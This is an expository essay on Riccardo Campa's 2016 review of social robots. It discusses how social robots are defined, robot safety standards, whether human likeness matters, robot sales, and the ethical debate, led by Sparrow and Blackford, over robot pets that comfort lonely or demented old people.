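# Riccardo Campa's Review of Social Robots Research and Its Ethical Questions

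## What is Campa's review, and what does it count as a social robot?

Social robotics is the branch of robotics that builds machines to interact with people, such as robot pets that respond to stroking, small talking figures for classrooms, and household devices that remind old people to take their pills. Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study of how people and robots communicate, cooperate and share space. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes HRI as a field that draws on psychology, sociology and human-computer interaction (HCI), the older study of how people use computers.

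Riccardo Campa's *The Rise of Social Robots* (2016) is an eight-page review of writing on social robots and the ethical questions they raise. Campa is a professor of the sociology of science and technology at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. He writes on robotics and on transhumanism, the movement for using technology to go beyond human biological limits. The review appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a peer-reviewed online journal of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, where he was a fellow. Its first page gives the date as both February and March 2016.

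The article's five parts do not all concern the same machines. In part one, on social work, Campa defines social robots, takes up a dispute over robot pets and describes the use of robots in the care of old people. Parts two and three are about engineering, first the safety of robots that work close to people and then robots between a few millimetres and a few nanometres in size. In part four he traces a shift in robotics from machines that find their way and handle objects to machines that interact. In part five he discusses two design tools that human-robot interaction took over from human-computer interaction, the persona (an invented user based on data) and the scenario (a short story in which personas pursue a goal). He also argues there for his thesis that engineers will soon need the systematic help of sociologists and psychologists.

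Campa says in an endnote that some of the article's ideas come from section 1.4 of his book *Humans and Automata* (2015), which has the same main title as the article. In the book's preface, he states the thesis in almost the same words as in the article's abstract, except that he calls for engineers to collaborate with "social scientists" rather than specifically with sociologists. He compiled the book from earlier articles in English and Italian, updating them where robotics had advanced. Its other chapters cover unemployment, the ethics of robotics and military robots. The book is volume seven of a series on transhumanism and posthumanism, and Sebastian Trew (2018) gave it a three-page review in the journal *Acta Sociologica*. Apart from the book, the article's reference list includes nothing later than 2014, so the "recent literature" it covers ends about two years before publication.

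### A review without a search

Campa's paper is a narrative review, in which an author picks works and discusses them. Campa gives no search terms, databases or rule for including or excluding works. He lists 22 works. Twelve are books or conference volumes, one of them his own, and three more are pieces from those volumes. Springer published seven of the twelve, and he names its robotics series as a main source on where the field is going.

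A systematic review selects studies by set rules. For *A Systematic Review of Attitudes, Anxiety, Acceptance, and Trust Towards Social Robots* (2020), Naneva, Sarda Gou and colleagues registered their plan in advance and searched psychology and engineering databases for studies of what people think and feel about robots. The search returned 16,652 records, or 10,531 without duplicates. The team excluded most of these based on their titles and abstracts, assessed 324 articles in full, and kept 97 studies with more than 13,000 participants in total. Of the 227 articles excluded at the last stage, 130 measured none of the outcomes in question, and 40 did not use robots that met the team's checklist definition of a social robot.

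The 97 studies used different questionnaires, so Naneva and colleagues put every result on one scale from −1 to +1. For each study, they subtracted the questionnaire's neutral point from the mean score, divided by the questionnaire's range and multiplied by two. A mean of 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral, becomes 0.25. The average score for people's feelings towards social robots, weighted by sample size, was 0.27, which they interpret as slightly positive.

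Campa's article does not contain the data needed to produce such a number. He writes that robots are "increasingly used in the care of the elderly" but gives no count, although counts existed. *Health Care Social Robots in the Age of Generative AI*, a 2025 review protocol, cites sales of 1,300 units of the robot seal Paro in Japan between 2005 and 2010. Readers also cannot tell from the article whether a work it discusses is typical or whether it omits a contrary one.

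The rules of a systematic review also limit what it can cover. Naneva and colleagues could average only what earlier researchers had chosen to measure, which in 94% of the studies meant some form of questionnaire. In 30%, the sample consisted of student volunteers. Averaging questionnaire scores can't settle whether a robot pet deceives its owner, or who should sit on a design team. A narrative review can take up such questions and can discuss a paper on artificial muscles alongside one on dementia care. Campa set out to do this by drawing on two literatures whose authors, he says, do not read each other. A narrative review also made sense when he was writing, because about two thirds of the 97 studies date from 2014 or later, and a systematic review of attitudes would have had few to draw on. The wider field has since grown far beyond what one reader can cover. *What happens when robots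 move out of factories and into our everyday lives?* summarises an analysis of more than 5,300 publications from 1989 to 2024, with the peak in 2021.

### Darling's definition, condition by condition

Campa takes his definition of a social robot from Kate Darling, then an intellectual property researcher at the MIT Media Lab. She describes it as a "physically embodied, autonomous agent" that communicates and interacts with people "on an emotional level". It also follows social behaviour patterns, has various "states of mind" and adapts to what it learns. She distinguishes social robots from computers, and from industrial or service robots that are not designed to evoke feelings and mimic social cues.

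The definition comes from a law paper, *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012), in which Darling asks whether people's habit of projecting emotions onto robots might lead to limited legal protection for robot companions. That question concerns the robots people grow attached to. A definition written for engineers, or for a survey of care technology, might have left emotion out.

A social robot must have a body, which excludes anything that exists only on a screen or as a voice. The autonomy requirement is less clear, because Darling's definition doesn't specify how much autonomy is needed. A robot that picks its next movement from a short list without an operator is autonomous, but much less so than one that sets its own course through a busy ward.

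"On an emotional level" could describe the machine or the person. Darling's explanation suggests it describes the person. In a shorter version of the paper for the *IEEE Spectrum* blog (2012), she writes that people form emotional relationships with these robots because they perceive them differently from toasters, and that the robots are not "inherently different". Similarly, the robots follow social behaviour patterns in the passage that Campa quotes, but in the blog post it is our interactions with the robots that follow them.

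Darling sensibly puts "states of mind" in quotation marks, since her argument does not need a robot to have a mind. The phrase is workable if it means that the robot displays something like contentment or distress and changes the display in response to what people do. On learning, she reports that Paro learns to recognize individual voices. Taken strictly, the learning condition would exclude a robot dog with a fixed set of tricks, no matter how fond its owner became of it.

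Five machines show where the main conditions bite.

| Machine | Body | Acts without an operator | Built to engage feelings | Social robot for Darling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIBO, Sony's robot dog | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paro, the robot seal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Factory arm | Yes | Yes, within its program | No | No |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Yes | Yes | No | No, unless the owner's feelings count |
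| Chatbot | No | Yes, in conversation | Often | No |

AIBO and Paro are among Darling's own examples, and the factory arm is the sort of machine she means to exclude. The vacuum cleaner is harder to classify. Darling notes that people talk to their Roombas and feel gratitude towards them, though the Roomba wasn't designed for that. It is an appliance if the definition depends on design, but if it depends on the owner's response, the same model can be a social robot in one flat and an appliance in the next. When she sketches a definition that lawmakers could use, she requires only an embodied object with "a certain degree of autonomous behavior" and a design meant for social interaction. She drops emotion, states of mind and learning, but warns that the definition might still be too broad, or might miss robots that engage people by accident.

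A chatbot does not count as a social robot because it has no body, though it may meet every other criterion. *Digital Companionship* (2025), a study of people who use the companion chatbot Replika and the assistant ChatGPT, describes deep emotional engagement among most of the Replika users, along with lasting doubt about what the chatbot is. One user takes it for walks in the park on a phone. If users' feelings were the only criterion, Replika would have a better claim to being a social robot than the Roomba.

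### Why shape matters to Campa

Campa observes from Darling's examples, which include dolls, a dinosaur, a seal and several MIT robots, that social robots are mainly humanoid or animaloid (shaped like a human or an animal). He says their shape is of "fundamental importance" because they are meant to interact with people emotionally, and emotional interaction depends on sight and touch as much as on speech.

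If people respond to what they see and touch, then a robot's look and feel will affect their response, but it does not follow that the robot must resemble a living thing. The definition has no condition about shape. In *What Makes a Robot Social?*, Henschel, Laban and Cross (2021) report a classification of social robots by Baraka and colleagues that includes robots modelled on man-made objects and purely functional ones such as drones. They also give evidence that a human form can be a disadvantage, because it leads people to expect human abilities. Long-term users of the humanoid Pepper were disappointed when it could not keep up a conversation. MiRo's developers gave it features of puppies, kittens and rabbits partly to keep expectations low. Shape matters in these cases, as Campa says, but a closer likeness to a person is not always an improvement.

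### Rival definitions

Henschel and colleagues found no agreed definition of a social robot among researchers. Naneva and colleagues wrote their definition as a sorting tool. Under this definition, a social robot is a physical agent that mimics the behaviour, appearance or movement of a living being, has features such as eyes that let people see it as a social entity, can interact through a social interface, and can convey information in words or otherwise. The definition includes likeness to a living thing, which Campa infers from examples, but not autonomy, emotion, states of mind or learning.

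Sarrica, Brondi and Fortunati (2020), in *How many facets does a "social robot" have?*, studied how social robots are defined in articles that the *International Journal of Social Robotics* published from 2009 to 2015 and in popular online sources. According to a summary by Henschel and colleagues, the scientific definitions share a few traits: a physical body, some or full autonomy, and social interaction through communicating, cooperating and making decisions, which human observers interpret as social by current norms. Emotion is not among these traits either. Sarrica and colleagues expect future disputes to be more about how autonomous and how social the robots are than about what they are for.

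The dispute over autonomy affects which studies a review can include. Wang and colleagues count "Wizard-of-Oz" studies, in which a hidden person works the robot, among the typical methods of HRI. A strict autonomy condition would exclude these studies because they test how people react to a puppet. Naneva and colleagues set no such condition, so they can include them. The difference hardly matters for a question about first impressions, since participants believe the robot is acting by itself. But autonomy matters a good deal for Campa's case about care. That case starts from a growing demand for care workers, and a robot that needs an operator does little to meet a staff shortage.

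The emotional condition in Darling's definition fits poorly with some of the robots in the review. Campa's main example in part five is a robot that finds its way through a city by asking pedestrians for directions. This is social interaction by any ordinary standard, but it involves little emotion, so the robot probably does not meet the definition. The robots in part three fit even less well, and Campa himself says that they would interact with people in a completely different way. The traits that Sarrica and colleagues collected would have suited the article better than the definition he chose. Dropping emotion altogether would also be a problem, because the dispute over robot pets is about attachment, and a definition that leaves out attachment does not pick out the machines that provoke it.

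### Definitions since the language models

Campa wrote before large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text, enabled machines to converse fluently. Two definitions from 2025 and 2026 still do not require a social robot to use a language model. *Health Care Social Robots in the Age of Generative AI* describes social robots as interactive robots designed to engage with people in a social or collaborative way, often by mimicking human behaviour, and does not require them to be autonomous. *User Needs and Preferences for Multimodal Interaction in Social Robots for Later-Life Support* (2026) keeps emotional interaction in its definition and allows the robots to be "autonomous or semi-autonomous". The newer term "generative social robots" appears, for instance, in the title of *Knowledge-Based Design Requirements for Generative Social Robots in Higher Education* (2026).

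The closest thing to a definition that accounts for language models is the rule Wang and colleagues used to select 86 studies of robots that use them. They count anything with a physical body or a simulated physical presence, such as a figure in virtual reality, as a robot, and they deliberately exclude chatbots. The rule covers all robots, including industrial arms, so it doesn't define what makes a robot social. It also includes virtual figures, which Darling's "physically embodied" criterion would exclude.

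*Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026) reports that developers of care robots usually add a foundation model as a conversation module to an existing machine, such as Pepper or NAO, and leave the systems that control its movements largely unchanged. Such a robot can answer unscripted questions while its arms follow scripted routines, so whether it is "autonomous" depends on whether one means its conversation or its movement. Since the conversation module could run just as well on a phone, the body is now the main difference between a social robot and a chatbot. Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019) had already asked in *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* what that body is for, given that most such robots can do their job without physically handling anything and that a virtual agent is simpler and cheaper.

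## What research on human-robot interaction does the review bring together?

Engineers have mostly given robots bodies for moving around or handling things. In part four of the review, Campa follows Takayuki Kanda and Hiroshi Ishiguro, whose book *Human-Robot Interaction in Social Robotics* (2013) describes these tasks, navigation and manipulation, as the main streams of robotics until recently. They argue that the field now has to take on a third task, interaction.

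A navigating robot, such as a cart that takes clean linen around a hospital, observes its surroundings with cameras and laser scanners, builds a model of them and plans a route through the model. Robot arms perform manipulation tasks. An arm that fits a part to a car door, for example, has to find a combination of joint movements that brings the part to the right place without hitting anything, which takes a lot of planning when the arm has many joints.

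Interaction is harder to plan because people react to what the robot does. Henschel and colleagues report that in April 2020 a German supermarket put the humanoid robot Pepper at its checkout to remind shoppers of new hygiene rules. To do this well, a robot has to notice a shopper, speak when the shopper will listen, and respond to the shopper's reaction. Campa calls the shift a "paradigm change", which is a little strong, since a robot that shows a guest to a hotel room still has to navigate there.

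### Why robots and people used to be kept apart

Campa's account of safety, in part two, comes largely from Sami Haddadin's *Towards Safe Robots* (2014). Haddadin divides human-robot interaction (HRI) into two branches. Cognitive and social HRI (cHRI) draws on psychology, cognitive science and related fields to study how people and robots might interact socially. Physical HRI (pHRI) is about designing and controlling robots so that physical contact with them is safe and useful. If a robot hands someone a cup, for example, pHRI researchers would study the speed of its arm and the strength of its grip, and cHRI researchers would study whether the person can tell when the robot is about to let go.

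For a long time engineers could avoid most of these problems. Industrial robots were heavy and had little physical contact with people, and the few small robots that moved around freely were too slow and predictable to be dangerous. Safety standards therefore kept robots and people in separate workspaces. Separation is effective and requires almost no knowledge of how people behave, but it's useless for a robot that people are supposed to stroke or lean on.

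Campa says that breakthroughs in design and control, and developments in cHRI in particular, "opened the road" to social robotics. Giansanti (2021), in *The Social Robot in Rehabilitation and Assistance*, similarly describes social robots as collaborative robots (machines made to work alongside people) that have come to specialise in social interaction. The dates don't fit this account very well. In 2014, Haddadin was still describing close cooperation in factories as a recent effort, but Campa quotes Kanda and Ishiguro as saying that Japanese companies were developing animal-like and human-like robots between 1990 and 2000. A small robot dog was too weak to do much harm, so people could have one at home long before factories removed the fences around their robots.

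### Muscles, motors and brakes

A robot strong enough to lift things cannot rely on weakness to make it safe. Campa notes that a technical device may become more effective but less safe, or safer but less effective. He cites a 2013 chapter by Dongjun Shin and three co-authors on actuators, the parts that move a robot's joints. He gives no figures, but an earlier paper from the same line of research shows how large the trade-off is.

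Shin, Sardellitti and colleagues (2010), in *Design and Control of a Bio-Inspired Human-Friendly Robot*, describe an arm driven by pneumatic artificial muscles, which contract when air fills them. The muscles are light and strong, and they give way when someone pushes against them. They are also slow, and their force is hard to predict, so the team added a small electric motor at the joint. A controller signals the muscles to produce the desired force, measures the difference between the desired and actual force, and uses the motor, which responds much faster, to make up the difference.

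In tests on a single elbow joint, the muscles alone could follow a force command that varied up to about six times a second (6 Hz), and the muscles and motor together could follow one of up to 26 Hz. The team assessed safety by simulating the arm's effective mass, roughly the mass a person would feel in a collision with it. In the posture they chose, this was at most 0.98 kg, compared with 2.11 kg for a human arm and 24.88 kg for the PUMA 560, a conventional industrial robot. Collision energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so at one metre per second the industrial arm would carry about 12.4 joules and the new arm about 0.5.

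An arm can be light simply because it is weak, so Shin and colleagues divided each arm's effective mass by the load it could carry. The industrial arm was still about 36 times worse. The comparison covers only the arm's inertia, not its speed or the softness of its surface, which also affect how badly a collision hurts.

The muscles create their own danger because they store energy as compressed air. If one bursts, the joint can jerk violently, and a small motor is too weak to stop it. Shin and colleagues were already planning to add brakes for this reason. The chapter that Campa cites compares muscles paired with a motor to muscles paired with a brake. The brake absorbed large impacts better and used less energy when the arm adjusted its force less than twice a second, but it gave less precise control. The chapter suggests using the brake in joints such as the waist, where efficiency matters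 more than precision. A designer can therefore choose a different compromise for each joint, since "effectiveness" and "safety" each cover several goals that can conflict.

### What the safety standards require now

Haddadin expected standards bodies to write new rules for robots that work close to people, and for factories they have. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a thorough revision of ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by Matthias Umbreit, a member of ISO's robotics committee, describes three ways in which the standard lets a person and a robot share a space:

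- In hand-guided control, the person leads the robot by hand.
- In speed and separation monitoring, the system keeps track of the distance between them and adjusts the robot's movement to it.
- In power and force limiting, the robot may touch the person, but only within set limits.

The third method usually works without a fence. The standard distinguishes contact that traps part of the body, such as a hand against a table, from contact that only pushes it away. It limits pressure, which matters most for sharp edges, and force, which matters for broad or padded surfaces. An installation must also have an emergency stop and a reduced-speed function that keeps the robot at or below 250 millimetres per second. Very weak robots are now a separate class, with less strict requirements for their control systems.

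Since 7 September 2026, manufacturers who follow the standard have been able to presume that they meet the safety requirements it covers in the European Union's Machinery Directive. A new Machinery Regulation replaces that directive on 20 January 2027, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026).

Almost none of this applies to the robots in Campa's part one. The part of the standard that deals with installations excludes health care, consumer products and service robots to which the public has access (ISO, 2025). A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots but not robot toys or medical devices (ISO, 2014). A robot dog sold as a toy and a robot seal sold as a medical device therefore fall outside both robot standards, though other rules on toys and medical devices may apply to them.

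A revision of ISO 13482 that covers service robots in general was awaiting final approval in June 2026. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) presents South Korean technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee's criticism that the proposed text deals with hazards and risk assessment but sets no limits and proposes no test methods. If Lee is right, engineers will find clearer numerical limits for a factory arm than for a robot that helps an old person out of a chair, even though the old person, unlike the factory worker, has probably had no training.

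Humanoids also have to keep their balance. Cutting the power makes most factory arms safe, but it can make a two-legged robot fall on someone standing beside it. ISO 25785-1, a planned standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively, was still a committee draft in June 2026 and covers only workplaces closed to the public. According to a guide summarised by Le Fil Robotique in September, none of the five ISO texts it reviewed on humanoid and legged robots had been published yet.

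China has moved faster. Its market regulator recently approved six national standards for humanoid robots, including one on how the robots perceive their environment, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a government draft that proposes at least 100 standards by 2028, including standards on ethics and on assessing social impact.

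Research has also concentrated on physical safety. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most were about physical safety, with fewer on security, standards or ethics. Yet Haddadin's two branches are hard to separate in a humanoid. Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, lists emotional influence and untrained users alongside balance among the risks that existing standards do not cover. According to Rocking Robots' *IEEE report calls for new standards to safely integrate humanoid robots*, a study group of the engineering association IEEE wants a robot's appearance to match its abilities, because false expectations can be dangerous. For example, someone may fall because they assume that a robot with hands can catch them, and limiting the force of its arm would not prevent this.

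### Robots a few millimetres long, or much less

Part three of the review is about much smaller machines. Campa's source is *Small-Scale Robotics* (2014), a volume edited by Igor Paprotny and Sarah Bergbreiter, who cover robots from several millimetres down to several nanometres in size. The possible uses include medicine, manufacturing, and search and rescue. The editors trace the ambition to the film *Fantastic Voyage*, in which a shrunken crew travels through a scientist's body to destroy a blood clot in the brain. (They date the film to 1968 instead of 1966 and describe the clot as a tumour.)

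The obstacles are making, controlling and powering the robots. A dust mite 0.4 millimetres long can cross rough ground in search of food, whereas the microrobots in the book had only limited autonomy and no onboard power source.

These machines do not belong in a review of social robots. They are less autonomous than the definition Campa borrows from Darling requires, and nobody designs them to engage people's feelings. The best case for including them is his opening remark that the social consequences of robotics depend partly on its technical direction, so sociologists should follow engineering. That would justify a chapter in a book on robots and society, but in an eight-page article the material takes up space that Campa could have used for evidence on how people respond to social robots.

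### Do people respond to a human likeness?

Campa explains why Japanese companies favour humanoids mainly by quoting Kanda and Ishiguro. They write that the human brain "does not react emotionally to artificial objects, such as computers and ...", but has many associations with the human face and can react positively to things that resemble a person.

The claim about artificial objects is too sweeping. In *Are friends electric?*, Prescott and Robillard (2020) cite studies of emotional attachment among owners of cleaning robots and soldiers who worked with bomb-disposal robots. Neither kind of robot looks like a person, but both move around, unlike a phone. *Digital Companionship* provides better evidence on phones and computers, since most of the Replika chatbot users in it felt deeply engaged with a companion on a screen.

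Kanda and Ishiguro could reply that these users respond to a character that talks like a person, not to the device it runs on. This reply is fair and may defend their claim about the brain, but it does not help the case for humanoid robots. If conversation is humanlike enough to affect people emotionally, a company does not need to build a robot with a face and arms.

They are more cautious about human likeness, saying only that people *can* react positively to it. Designers have long worried about the "uncanny valley", in which a robot that looks almost human makes people uneasy. People's reactions also depend on how independent a robot seems. Prescott and Robillard describe an experiment with Zeno, a robot with an expressive face. Children were more likely to call it "like a machine" if they saw the operator press a button on its chest to start it than if a remote command set off the same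 behaviour.

Experience with Pepper suggests that a good first reaction may not last. Henschel and colleagues report that the long-term users who found its conversation disappointing had lived with the robot for between eight months and more than three years. One said that other people who met Pepper quickly lost interest, and a home trial by the robot's manufacturer had a similar result. Long-term studies have often found that people lose interest in other robots too, so Pepper's human shape is probably not the whole explanation.

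The failure of the robot Jibo counts more against promising a relationship than against copying the human body. Its makers presented it in 2014 as a family robot that would form relationships with the people in a household. The company was laying off staff by 2017 and sold its assets in 2018, and in 2019 Jibo told its owners that its servers would soon shut down. Henschel and colleagues contrast this with the commercial success of Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant, which have no human form and are not meant to befriend anyone. But Jibo was a tabletop device with a round screen for a face, not a humanoid, and a product can also fail because of its price or because it does too little.

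Some developers, like those of MiRo, use animal shapes to keep expectations low. This makes sense, Prescott and Robillard explain, because a robot can talk like an adult while understanding less of a situation than a two-year-old does. Lower expectations do not seem to prevent attachment. In 2015 a Buddhist temple in Japan held a ceremony for AIBO robot dogs that were about to be dismantled, much like those priests there hold for dead pets.

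There is still a case for giving a social robot some kind of body. In a long-term home study by de Graaf and colleagues, summarised by Henschel and colleagues, users said that a robot needed to share their surroundings for them to accept it as social. Two-way interaction mattered even more to them, but a chatbot can offer that too. Touch is a clearer advantage, since Giansanti notes that a robot's touch often produces a positive response, and a chatbot has no body to touch. The soldiers' attachment to bomb-disposal robots also suggests that people can bond with a machine by working beside it, even without conversation. None of this requires a body that looks human. Campa's earlier point, that emotional interaction depends on sight and touch as well as speech, is easier to defend than the passage he quotes about faces.

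### Which robots are on sale now?

Kanda and Ishiguro reported that Sony had given up AIBO and its small humanoid QRIO, that Mitsubishi had stopped its Wakamaru project, and that Honda was continuing with ASIMO. Campa repeated this in 2016, but it soon went out of date. Sony released a redesigned AIBO in 2018. Honda stopped developing ASIMO the same year and retired it from public demonstrations in 2022. The Japanese telecommunications company NTT bought Jibo's assets in March 2020 and planned to offer the robot to businesses in health care and education rather than families.

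Humanoids have since returned, mainly as workers. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a release from the International Federation of Robotics, reports that about 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold worldwide for commercial and professional use in 2025. Most current applications are specialised, and many need a person to operate the robot remotely, so many of these robots would not meet the autonomy condition in Darling's definition. Xinhua reports that China has developed more than 400 humanoid models, over half of the world's total. With so many models and so few sales, the industry still seems to be looking for customers.

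In the same release, transport and logistics robots made up 47% of the professional service robots sold, at 117,500 units, so navigation, one of the two older streams in Kanda and Ishiguro's account, is still the bigger business. Hospitality robots came second. Most of them guide people, give information or provide a remote presence, which supports Kanda and Ishiguro's view that interaction would matter more. The figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers and do not cover the whole industry.

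Households bought far more robots, almost 34.2 million in 2025, but these were mainly mass-market domestic machines. The federation says that humanoids will need easier programming, better handling of objects, lower costs and standardised safety before they become practical everyday tools. Giansanti observed in 2021 that most social robots sold were children's toys.

Language models have improved social robots' conversation more than their bodies. A Pepper robot with a language model can keep up a conversation, which partly fixes the fault its long-term users complained about. It may also lead people to expect more of its arms and its understanding of what is happening around it, which have not improved as quickly.

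## Is it wrong to comfort lonely or ill old people with robots?

Campa's case for robots in care begins with the rising demand for carers as populations age, which technology offers new ways to meet. Campa takes the details from a 2012 article by Priska Flandorfer on ageing and socially assistive robots. Flandorfer reports that experts in several fields believe such technology lets old people live at home for longer. Surveillance systems can detect a fall, test blood pressure and warn a carer of heart trouble, while interactive robots remind people to take their medicine and help them to cook, eat and wash. She says the robots work alongside nurses and relatives and offer "emotional and physical relief".

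The two kinds of relief raise different problems. A mechanical hoist can lift someone who knows exactly what it is, but the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that a robot pet can't comfort anyone who knows it is a robot. Campa devotes two short paragraphs to the dispute that followed.

### Sparrow's case against robot pets

Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, wrote when Sony had sold about 90,000 AIBO robot dogs. He begins with what real pets do for people. Stroking an animal can lower blood pressure, and walking a dog brings its owner into contact with other people. An animal also depends on its owner, shows affection and has experiences of its own, and Sparrow thinks these are the things that make it a companion. From there he argues as follows:

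1. Robots have no feelings or experiences, and will have none for the foreseeable future, so a robot dog cannot love its owner or share anything with them.
2. Owners can therefore get the most important benefits of a pet only if they mistake the robot, consciously or unconsciously, for a real animal.
3. People have a duty to themselves to see the world accurately. The duty is weak, and some self-deception may even be virtuous, but it applies when a delusion leads someone to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship.
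4. It is wrong to design or sell a robot with the intention that people form attachments to it through this mistake. It may be wrong even if the maker only foresees that they will.

Sparrow compares robot pets to a virtual reality machine that convinces bedridden grandparents they are skiing and going to dances. He thinks few people would accept this as an answer to loneliness, even if the grandparents agreed to it. He doesn't object to robots as toys, and he likens giving an old relative a robot dog for entertainment to giving them a television. But he thinks the gift wrongs the relative if the giver hopes or foresees that they will treat it as a real pet.

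Campa's summary makes Sparrow's argument sound stricter than it is. Campa writes that if the search for truth is an "ethical imperative", we may judge both the makers and the buyers of companion robots unethical. Sparrow argues for only a weak duty and says it is "perhaps over-dramatic" to call the owner's mistake unethical, though he also, somewhat inconsistently, calls the owner's sentimentality "morally deplorable". He mainly blames the makers. The strength of the duty matters for care because a large enough benefit can override a weak duty, whereas "imperative" suggests a duty that no benefit could override.

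Campa also leaves out Sparrow's other argument, which does not depend on delusion. Sparrow says old people are lonely largely because children move away for work, couples separate and society treats the old badly. He calls it perverse to respond with robot pets instead of more human contact. When a family buys a robot, a shared problem also becomes a private purchase, and the community does not have to do anything.

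Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow, an aged-care consultant, apply this to care homes in *In the hands of machines?* (2006). They point out that many frail old people have regular human contact only with the staff who wash, dress and feed them or clean their rooms. Australians who live alone in old age spend on average over 79% of their waking time by themselves. Because staff account for 75–80% of the running costs of high-care homes in Australia, the Sparrows expect managers to use robots to cut staff, whatever the designers intend. They would accept robots that lift patients or carry trays as long as the hours of human care did not fall.

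Sparrow and Sparrow base this prediction about managers on budgets, not on cases of homes that had bought robots. But it matters for Campa's argument, because he treats the shortage of carers as a fact about population. They also report that aged-care nurses in Australia generally earned up to 25% less than nurses in acute care, so higher wages might ease part of the shortage that Campa wants robots to fill.

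### Does affection for a robot require a delusion?

The philosopher Russell Blackford replied to Sparrow in *Robots and reality* (2012). He agrees that something is seriously wrong with a life in ignorance of important truths, but adds that health and success may require some misunderstanding of reality. In Campa's summary, Blackford argues that people already indulge in this kind of sentimentality every day, and that a limited amount can coexist with ordinary honesty.

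Sparrow conceded nearly as much when he called the duty weak, so the two disagree mostly about degree. Blackford could treat an evening with a robot dog as a harmless indulgence, while Sparrow thinks the relationship is worthless and the time wasted. Campa makes them look further apart than they are by turning the weak duty into an imperative.

Sparrow and Sparrow give a better reason to care about the truth. They argue that most people want to have friends, not merely to believe they have them. A false belief leaves that wish unmet, however pleasant it is. This seems right for someone who wants a friend, but the argument has less force when a robot's owner only wants something soft to hold.

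In *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, Raffaele Rodogno (2016) questions whether there is any delusion. He starts from the paradox of fiction. It seems that we can only pity someone we believe exists, yet readers pity characters they know are imaginary. Whatever explains the reader's pity may also explain an owner's affection for a robot they know is a machine. In that case, the owner is not being sentimental in Sparrow's sense. Rodogno still worries about widespread use of substitute companions, because people might lose valuable ways of living that help define who they are.

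Sparrow gives a possible answer in his 2002 paper, where he concludes that owners who say they love a robot as they would a real pet, while admitting that it is a machine, must subconsciously hold mistaken beliefs. This is hard to accept, because if affection itself proves a hidden false belief, nothing an owner says or does could count against the theory. The same reasoning would also imply that everyone who has cried at a film is deluded.

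The comparison with fiction has limits. Unlike a novel, which ends, a robot stays in the room and responds. Publishers also don't tell readers that a novel's characters are real, but promotional material for AIBO described it as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". That is false advertising, and it would be wrong even if no owner believed it.

In a later paper, *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* (2020), Sparrow argues that cruelty to a robot can show a real vice, even if it never leads to cruelty to people or animals, but that acting out kindness to one is at best morally neutral. He reasons that virtue requires practical wisdom, and a wise person keeps track of the difference between a representation and the real thing. He makes an exception for the rare person who "might be forgiven for mistaking a robot for a real animal or person", whose spontaneous kindness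 may be virtuous.

So a confused patient who comforts a whimpering robot dog may show virtue, while a nurse who pats the same dog does not. Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, disputes this asymmetry and asks how much illusion it takes to prevent virtue. Rodogno's argument raises the same problem, since an owner who knows that the dog is a machine may be under no illusion.

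More recently, *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) connects the Sparrows' objection to informed consent, on the grounds that interacting with a social robot necessarily misinforms people about it. This claim is too strong for an owner who has read the manual, but such misinformation is a serious problem for someone who can't understand what the robot is.

### Is dementia an exception?

Campa suggests that robot pets for people with dementia could be one of the exceptions that Blackford allows. He writes that the priority with these patients is to stimulate and engage them, not to give them an objective picture of reality. A robot may help them communicate their emotions, feel less anxious and be in a better mood.

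Blackford's argument defends people who indulge themselves, so this does not follow from it. A person with severe dementia may take a purring robot for a cat because a nurse has put it on their lap. It makes little sense to blame the patient for breaching a duty to see the world accurately if they cannot fulfil it. But the nurse and the people who designed and bought the robot know what it is, and any duty they have not to deceive the patient is no weaker because the patient is easy to deceive.

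Carers face choices about deception without robots too. In *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025) describe Dresser's scale of deception. It begins with distracting patients or going along with a mistaken belief, and ends with outright lies, which she accepts only as a last resort to protect someone from harm. One man's wife became upset whenever he said goodbye, so he told her he was going shopping. She was less anxious because she expected him back soon.

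Campa's exception could rest on similar reasoning. A carer would need to show that the robot helps this particular patient a good deal, that correcting the patient would only cause distress, and that nothing less deceptive, such as a soft toy or a visitor, would work as well. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains a version of the first condition, which is that a system that pretends to care is problematic unless the benefit outweighs the deception. Wang and colleagues would also allow the deception if the therapeutic benefits greatly exceeded the ethical risks, but they ask who should decide this and whose interests might influence the decision. A manager who hopes to save on staff is a poor judge of whether the benefits are large enough. People in the early stages of dementia could say whether they would want a robot pet later, which would bring the case closer to the self-indulgence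 that Blackford defends.

Robots could greatly benefit old people and still infringe their dignity. According to *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Sharkey and Sharkey argue that treating robot babies or animals as living beings infringes old people's dignity. In one study that Wang and colleagues reviewed, a woman with severe dementia tried to undress a crying robot baby, apparently to check its nappy. Her family might well find this humiliating. In another study, a carer saw a patient "stepping into a mother role" with a LOVOT, a small wheeled robot, and staff said she rocked it and just wanted to sit with it. It is harder to see how this infringed her dignity.

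Campa also writes as if all patients with dementia were alike. Fourteen of the 26 studies in the review reported how severe their participants' dementia was, and 57% of those participants had mild dementia. Some people with mild dementia chose to treat the robot seal Paro as a real seal, though they knew it was a robot. One hospital patient told Paro "I love you" and remarked on its batteries. Other people's beliefs about whether Paro was real changed from day to day, or when the robot moved.

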